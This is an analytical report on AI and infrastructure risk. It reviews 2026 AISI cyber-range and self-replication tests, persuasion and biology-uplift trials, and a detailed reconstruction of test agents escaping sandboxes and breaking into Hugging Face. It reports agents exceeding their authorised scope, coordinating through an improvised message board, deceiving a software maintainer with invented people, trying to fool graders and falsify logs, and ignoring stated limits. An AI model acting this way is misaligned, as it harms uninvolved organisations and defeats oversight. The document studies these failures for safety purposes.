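Over those seven years a capable and persistent state never kept Ukraine's electricity off for long by hacking alone. Its missiles did much more damage, destroying transformers and power stations and causing months of rolling blackouts. Power can be restored quickly if the equipment still works and only has to be switched back on, but replacing destroyed equipment takes a long time.

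A remote attacker would therefore do the most lasting harm by making machines damage themselves. The FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports steps toward this. Attackers changed controllers' programs in ways that disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators' knowledge. An AI agent acting on its own could try the same thing, and might watch thousands of sites at once for signs of recovery. But if the cyberattack failed, the agent could not use missiles instead unless it controlled an army or had the help of one.

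The objection about a returning attacker is a good one, but past attacks only partly support it. Attackers have struck repeatedly and sabotaged repairs, but the victims recovered each time. Nobody has yet tried this on a whole country's services at once, in which case the number of repair crews could become the main limit on recovery.

### Reducing dependence and what it costs

Separating networks can limit the damage from outages and attacks. The rest of Europe kept its electricity during the Iberian blackout because the grid disconnected from Spain automatically, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* explains. A few hours later, some of the same links were helping Spain to restart. Permanent separation would have protected the rest of Europe equally well but left Spain without that help, so a link that disconnects quickly in an emergency and reconnects afterwards is better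 than no link. Maersk's computer in Ghana also shows the value of a disconnected copy, although it was disconnected only by luck.

Disconnecting is difficult because owners often don't know about all their connections. CISA warned that the attackers were finding mobile modems that staff, vendors or contractors had installed and perhaps never recorded, and that even well-run utilities should check for them. Full separation can also fail. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached them on USB drives. Current US advice is to take controllers off the public internet but let staff reach them through a secured gateway. This keeps most of the convenience of remote access but leaves attackers one well-guarded route to try.

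The FBI and EPA also tell utilities to practise running their plants by hand, which mostly takes labour. Plymouth had 16 affected sites. If each needed a half-hour visit every four hours, including travel, the city would need 48 hours of work a day, or six people on eight-hour shifts. A small town could perhaps manage that for a weekend but hardly for a year. The skill also fades if nobody uses it. A utility that cuts its field staff because remote control has made them unnecessary saves money every year, but it loses the ability to run its plants by hand without noticing the loss.

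Backups and spare parts shorten repairs only if they are ready and clean. Braham had a backup to restore. The FBI and EPA warn others to check that their backups don't contain the attacker's changes before restoring them. A spare controller is a modest expense, but a spare large power transformer costs millions of dollars, and a utility without one may wait two years or more for delivery. The power stations that restart a dead grid also need regular tests. According to Digital Substation, the final report on the Iberian blackout calls for compulsory tests every three years, after some units failed to start when operators needed them.

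Paper is the cheapest fallback when computers fail, but also the slowest. During the CrowdStrike failure, doctors in England could still see patients, but without the electronic records they normally check. In October 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to plan for working without their computers and to keep the plans on paper or elsewhere offline. Most organisations could not do all their normal work this way, so they also have to decide in advance what to postpone.

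Some drills have included an opponent. In November 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA had engineers try to restart a blacked-out grid on Plum Island, off New York, while a team of mock attackers worked against them. Such exercises are expensive and rare, but they test recovery during an attack, which accidental outages cannot do.

All these measures cost money every year but help only in years with an outage or attack. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) cites experts who say that funding isn't keeping pace with the threat. The strongest practical objection to relying on reduced dependence is that towns and companies may not pay for these methods until after an attack, even though the methods work.

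### People as attackers, and events nobody has seen

The attacks in Ukraine and NotPetya happened years before today's AI agents existed. Hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 industrial devices in a campaign that began in November 2023, according to the FBI, CISA and other agencies. The official notices on the water attacks of July 2026 don't mention AI. The attackers may have used it, but it isn't clear that they needed it. One industry executive told MeriTalk that exposed controllers and default passwords may have been enough.

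This record supports part of the misuse claim, because it shows that people already have the motive and skill to attack essential services. It also provides a baseline for measuring how much AI adds to attackers' capabilities. Human attackers have had reasons to hold back, since a state that blacks out another country risks retaliation. But NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and even hit companies in Russia, so relying on attackers' restraint is risky.

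Recovery in all these cases is weak evidence about the next one. If each large failure had a chance *q* of becoming a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* failures would be

(1 − q)ⁿ.

The chance of recovering from all six failures is still about 5 per cent when *q* is 39 per cent, so six recoveries can't rule out a very dangerous world. After a thousand recoveries, the corresponding figure for *q* would be 0.3 per cent, but only for failures like those thousand. If infrastructure has a threshold like the one in Buldyrev's model, recovering from smaller losses would be little evidence of where it is.

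A new kind of failure may also defeat defences that have worked for decades. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage. The automatic defences in Spain and Portugal activated as designed, but the grid still collapsed within seconds.

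## Controlled tests of what AI systems can do

The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 first spent months inside the power companies' networks. Researchers now test how much of that kind of work an AI system can do by itself, and whether it does any of it without being asked. Many of these tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, often before release.

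What a test shows depends on what the researchers ask the model to do. If they order it to attack, the test measures its ability, which is relevant both to human misuse and to AI acting alone. If the model attacks something nobody told it to attack, the result is mainly evidence about AI acting alone. Trials in which people do a task with a model's advice measure uplift, meaning how much the advice helps them, so they are evidence about misuse.

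### Attacks through networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

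Another range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems, so it more closely resembles the attacks on power and water companies. Mythos Preview failed this range in April because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the attempt revealed little about its skill with industrial machines. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the model had solved both ranges. In December, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy.

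| Range | Model and date of report | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
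| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would have at least three more successes in about 18 per cent of such comparisons. The fact that Cooling Tower was solved for the first time makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easier to attack than a defended network. Nobody watches for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI also gives the model access to the network at the start. The results therefore apply to small, badly protected networks that an attacker has already entered. Such networks exist in important places, as the exposed water controllers in Minnesota showed.

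Zero Energy removes some of these weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way to break in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Twelve successes in twelve runs leave some doubt about the true success rate, because a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about once in twenty series. But the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is much too large to be explained by chance.

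Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the new range had automatic protection on its computers but still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was small, used no cloud services and had no real users. AISI also made a setup mistake that let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a well-built network than of whether they can break into one.

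AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with a larger budget, better tools or a human guide. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyberdefence agency, as warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both views fit the evidence, since some companies have excellent security teams, while others have badly arranged networks, and many small ones have no security team.

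Results from tests on real products are also mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software. But it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones.

These results bear on both dangers, although AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Since the models needed no help, a person might have to supply little more than a target and a payment. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so attempts on a thousand similar networks would cost about $168,000. A criminal group could afford that, and perhaps so could an AI that could earn money online.

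Both would have to get past the developer's safeguards, which AISI had switched off. These filters block dangerous requests and actions, and they would also hinder a rogue AI as long as it ran on its developer's computers. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. The time needed to find a method that worked on nearly any request had grown from minutes to several hours.

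An attacker can also avoid the developer by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models had about the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if that gap holds, open-weight models could match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027. Two models are a weak basis for a forecast, but the gap suggests that safeguards on the best models only delay misuse.

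AI systems' cyber abilities are growing quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

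### Copying itself and staying online

To survive a shutdown, an AI would need to copy itself to computers its developer does not control. AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests from April 2025, divides this job into obtaining money and computing power, taking the file of numbers that makes up a model, installing it elsewhere, and keeping it running. The best model at the time could rent computers in a test setting and take a copy of a weakly protected model. It did worse at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

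In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It thought an attempt was still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. Computer Weekly reported the related finding that early signs of autonomy appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously.

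A success rate on separate tasks can make the whole job look easier than it is. Suppose that each of the four parts had a 60 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of completing all four would be

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

An AI that could try ten times would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only if its failures went unnoticed and nobody blocked the next attempt. Good monitoring might therefore protect more than making any single step harder. The tests predate the models that solved AISI's ranges in 2026, and those models would probably score higher.

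These results matter mainly for an AI acting alone, because a person can download an open-weight model or open an account. They also matter if someone deliberately releases a self-copying AI. In both cases the AI depends heavily on connectivity, because it has to send a very large file to other computers.

### Acting without permission

Whether an AI would use such abilities unasked is a separate question. In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges. It had given the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

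In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust, as NotPetya did. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. As part of the same effort, the agent sent messages and harmful files directly to real people. AISI also recorded attempts to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

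AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent deceiving a real person over a sustained period without being specifically told to.

Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, in what must have been nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures suggest that such actions occurred in about 21 per cent of Mythos 5's runs and 3 per cent of Sol's, but the runs were not independent, because some agents built on the work of others. The remaining five models did nothing similar in a total of 44 runs, or about nine each. That offers little reassurance, because a model that misbehaved in one run in twenty would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through nine runs without incident.

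The set-up was part of the reason the agents misbehaved. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. OpenAI points out that AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, though. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that the people were real.

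These agents were still trying to finish a task that people had given them. The runs are good evidence that an AI can do harm without a harmful user, but they don't show that it had any aim of its own, let alone lasting control over humanity. The agents had also been assigned to break into something. An agent that books flights would probably have less reason to try a supply-chain attack, even if it sometimes broke smaller rules.

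Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that AISI found every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests, meaning that the model did something prohibited or outside the task's limits to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests.

To study the more serious behaviour safely, AISI then had language models simulate the whole setting, including the internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, again with its cyber filters off, completed a forbidden supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

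Two features of the test make the 29.2 per cent hard to interpret. A model may behave differently if it suspects that its surroundings are fake, which AISI considers the main limitation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) also explains that Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. The two older models never asked. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of Astra's attacks, so the figure partly reflects the absence of a supervisor.

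OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to exceed its access or get around controls. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding, because good behaviour in those settings is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it faces a hard cyber task.

AISI responded by pausing its riskiest tests. It resumed most of them around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI then ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The models were skilled enough to take over the simulated network but had no route to a stranger's software project. This supports the weak form of the connectivity claim, because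 cutting the internet connection removed a class of possible harm without making the models less capable.

### Persuading people

An AI that can't reach machines might still persuade people. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

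The study tested more than opinions, because people gave up something of their own when they donated. The result also weakens Timothy Lee's argument that an AI would persuade badly because it has no friends and can't meet anyone. But donating to a cause is legal and usually makes people feel good, so the study doesn't show that an AI could get someone to commit a crime, keep a dangerous secret or go on helping for months.

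An earlier study suggests that training and instructions affect a model's persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the listener. Researchers from AISI and elsewhere, who published the study in Science in December 2025, had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Special training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

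Persuasion is relevant to both dangers, but the earlier study probably matters more for misuse at present. A political group or fraudsters could train an open-weight model to persuade, while an AI acting alone would usually be limited to the training it already had.

Contacting more people helps an AI find willing helpers but makes it harder to keep the request secret. If one person in 10,000 would commit a crime for a stranger who asked in the right way, an AI that approached a million people would find about a hundred helpers, but the other 999,900 could report the request. This approach also needs a large network. An AI with a single contact would be much less likely to find a willing helper and would have to change that person's mind, which is harder than the task in either study.

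### Advising people in a laboratory

A biological attack is one of the main examples of a catastrophe that needs few digital connections. Computer Weekly reported that some AI systems already outperformed researchers with doctorates on AISI's tests of biological and chemical knowledge. But a beginner with good instructions can still ruin an experiment, because laboratory work takes more than knowledge.

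Hong and colleagues describe a randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only ordinary internet sources. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of making a virus.

In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the group without it. These results give no sign that AI helped people finish. But with so few completions, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the completion rate.

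There were hints of a smaller benefit in the individual tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI systems have since improved a great deal at other tasks. It is still good evidence that a model with high scores on knowledge tests does not necessarily make beginners competent at laboratory work. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about trained people, who might need advice on only one difficult step.

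The result is mainly relevant to people who want to use AI to make a weapon. It also matters for an AI acting on its own, which would need people to do the same physical work. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine it finding assistants with access to a biology laboratory, who would probably be more skilled than Hong's novices.

### Routes that need few connections

Persuasion has the best experimental support of the routes that do not need dense connectivity. It requires only a text conversation, and AI systems already do it better than some professionals. But the evidence covers opinions and donations, and a poorly connected AI would have to persuade the particular people around it to take much larger risks. It might be able to learn who those people were. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that worked out which organisation was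 running it and inferred the identity of a human operator.

Controlled tests partly support the idea that an AI could reach an unconnected target through a supply-chain attack. A company that installs an infected program carries it past its own defences, even onto machines outsiders cannot reach, so the target does not need an open connection. But AISI's agents used the real or simulated internet to approach software projects, so its tests do not show what an AI could do if its only outlet were the code its own company asked it to write.

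The trial found no significant help from mid-2025 models for novices doing laboratory work. This route therefore has little experimental support so far, which is a reason to doubt it but does not prove it would fail.

The experiments therefore support the weak form of the connectivity claim better than the strong one. They show that AI systems can do the most when they have a network, but they don't show whether an AI without one could cause a catastrophe with a few human helpers. Researchers could study that more directly by giving an AI one willing helper but no network access, setting them a difficult but harmless physical project, and comparing their progress with that of a helper working alone.

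## AI agents that entered real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The technical report that OpenAI published in August is the fullest account of what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best source for what they wrote to each other and in their reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

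### The task and the early warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests of hacking skill. In each test, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store that could reach the internet.

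Some of the tests were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tests that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved test was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. The longer an agent worked on a test, the more likely it was to look for a way around it.

OpenAI had several warnings before July. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Others found these notes and began to reply, which turned the store into a message board. By 26 May some agents had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On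 4 July the store failed because the agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner, and explains that the managers who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant.

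### What the agents reached

A new message board appeared within about a day. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. A few hours later, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

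On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to read private files on one of the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. In under 13 hours the agents went from this foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They copied four private code repositories and some private test data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

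The agents also had targets besides Hugging Face. They took over someone's test application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. They stored files in a stranger's account at another firm, which OpenAI does not name. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

The lasting damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models or datasets, though the company had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent could have deleted or restarted the company's servers but decided not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials.

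### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were instead trying to learn how to fool a grader. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any test. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would show how the grader worked.

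Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 seemed to be looking mainly for information about the grader, and about 30 for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two aims are hard to separate, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. The agents were wrong about the grader, because OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had found the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

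The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same problem but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did.

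Many of the agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. They succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. They nearly always reasoned about fooling the automated grader, and very rarely about hiding from people.

These findings depend partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators used it to read most of the transcripts because there were about 1,300, many of them millions of words long or close to it. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are more certain than the account of motives.

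### How people found and stopped them

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. It locked the agents out on 13 July. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know who was behind it. It could tell that the attacker was an autonomous system, but not which model the system used. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

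The company also tried to analyse the attack with other developers' commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, and blocked its requests. It used an open-weight model instead.

OpenAI learned of its role in the attack after an alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity in its own systems. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI made this request twelve days after the agents had first regained internet access.

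OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and cut the test environment off from the package store. By 23 July it thought it had shut down every job that used a model from the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version to shut down.

The attack had already slowed by the time Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, although some outside process probably ended their runs. The drop in activity afterwards resembled that of a network losing its hubs, but it is weak evidence that the attack depended on the coordinators, because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment.

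### Other companies' agents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, so Furze thinks they reasonably assumed the systems were part of the exercise. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the incidents dated back to April, and that a malicious software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

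Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 21 incidents. The rate may not apply elsewhere, because it depends on how often a test has an unintended open connection. But behaviour too rare to appear in a small safety test can still matter to a company that runs agents on a large scale.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company in much the same way. Meta's and Anthropic's incidents both involved Irregular, the security firm that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Meta blamed a mistake in Irregular's set-up, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and the firm.

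Furze also describes an August report by the Australian broadcaster ABC that a man's personal AI agent had hacked his gym's website, and that another customer had lost a place on a waiting list. The harm was trivial, but this agent was not taking a hacking test. If its owner did not ask for the hack, the case is some evidence that agents can take unsanctioned actions in everyday use too.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Australian gym |
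| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Exploit a given flaw in test software | Hack systems in a simulated exercise | Complete a hacking test | A personal errand, apparently a booking |
| Connection left open | A package store that could reach the internet | Internet access that the instructions denied | Internet access through a faulty set-up | Ordinary internet access |
| Systems reached | Hugging Face, an application on Modal, an account at another firm, OpenAI itself | Three organisations | One company | The gym's website |
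| Harm | Stolen credentials and private data, servers rebuilt | Break-ins, and a malicious package that ran on 15 systems | A break-in | A lost place on a waiting list |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later review | Unclear | Unclear |
| What ended it | Many runs stopped, then Hugging Face and OpenAI cut access | Apparently the end of each test | Unclear | Unclear |
| What ran outside the developer's computers | Small control programs | The malicious package | Nothing known | Unclear |

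AISI's test agents approached a real software project in the same month, so OpenAI's incident was probably not a freak event. But AISI's runs and all the laboratory cases came from hacking tests with safeguards off or reduced, so they are weak evidence about how agents behave in other work.

### Reach without lasting independence

An AI that can reach other people's computers can't necessarily run on them. OpenAI's agents left small programs on Hugging Face's servers that collected new orders and sent back results, but the models themselves apparently ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. When OpenAI ended an agent's run, that agent stopped, even if it had left programs behind. Hugging Face could also end the intrusion into its own systems by closing the routes in. A model that had copied itself to rented servers would have been much harder to stop.

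Agents near the end of their runs passed notes to successors, and one gave its research to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. A group of short-lived agents can therefore continue a project for days if it has somewhere to store files.

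Training may also have preserved the behaviour. The main research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after using improvised channels, which made them more likely to use them again. Erasing the board in July removed the messages, but the model could still start another. OpenAI eventually locked away the model itself, which it could do because it held all the known copies.

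### Whether the agents were "rogue"

Commentators disagree about whether to call these agents rogue, largely because to some the word means that a machine has developed its own purposes and turned against people. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software researcher in Hyderabad, told The New Indian Express that the realistic danger is an agent pursuing a legitimate goal in a way its makers did not foresee. K. Ramarao Kanneganti, technology chief at an AI company, compared such an agent to a cleaner who is allowed to use only the front door, finds it locked, and looks for another way in.

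Furze also rejects the word, though he still thinks the incidents should worry people. He cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who criticised a popular essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as civilisations that felt giddy or desperate. Seth is right that such language makes it easy to read too much into the messages. But whether or not the agents felt anything, their actions are on record, and Hugging Face had to replace its credentials.

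A second group of critics blames people. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the main lessons as old ones about isolating anything that runs code and protecting credentials. In this view, only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability.

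There is a strong case that OpenAI was negligent. It resumed the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the package store. It was not running its monitors for dangerous reasoning on these tests, and it says they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its public products. These are the company's own figures, from tests it ran with hindsight, but they suggest that the incident was preventable.

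Others consider it an early form of losing control. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot" for that danger. Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". By September, researchers found it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away and follow its own agenda, according to Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

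An incident can involve both negligence and loss of control. OpenAI's weak isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them went on to attack a company they had recognised as off limits. Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI does not require hostility, so it arguably covers these agents.

### Schneier's argument about given goals

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, an essay adapted from a talk he gave in August, Schneier (2026) argues that an AI can do harm without being hostile, because people always leave something out when they state a goal. Someone asked to fetch a coffee knows without being told not to snatch it from a stranger. An AI may lack that background knowledge and satisfy the words of the request while defeating its purpose.

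Schneier illustrates how this could cause wide harm with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them. The cheat went unnoticed for years. He thinks an AI told to maximise performance while passing the tests might invent the same trick, and its owners might never find out. He expects AI to find similar loopholes in tax codes and financial regulations. He considers it worse for an AI to do this unprompted than at a person's request, because the unprompted case could go undetected.

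The incidents partly support that ranking, which bears directly on the claim that people are the nearer danger. Anthropic's break-ins went unreported for months, until another company's accident prompted a search. Hugging Face, though, noticed OpenAI's agents within days, and criminals hide their work too. Schneier has shown how unprompted harm could escape notice, but has not shown that it is more common or more severe.

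His argument also implies that an AI could do more kinds of damage without any special connection. An AI that found a loophole in financial rules would not need to break into a bank, since its owner could carry out the trades. Firms that used similar systems might exploit the same loophole at the same time. Because this harm depends on people acting on an AI's output, separating industrial controls from the internet would not stop it.

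The OpenAI case only partly fits Schneier's account. He thinks an AI cheats because it has no concept of the limits, but many of these agents described the limits correctly and then ignored them. Some also stopped pursuing the goal they had been given. In one project, agents that had taken on aims from each other's messages risked failing their own tests, or deliberately ended their runs early, to collect information for the others. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in other settings, so this may have been a misapplied habit, but better-written instructions to each agent might not have prevented it.

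### What ordinary connections made possible

These agents used exposed credentials, the public internet and services that companies rely on every day. Those are enough for an AI to do real harm that no person ordered, without widespread robots or networked power stations. An organisation's exposure also depends partly on other people's security, since Hugging Face had no part in setting up OpenAI's test.

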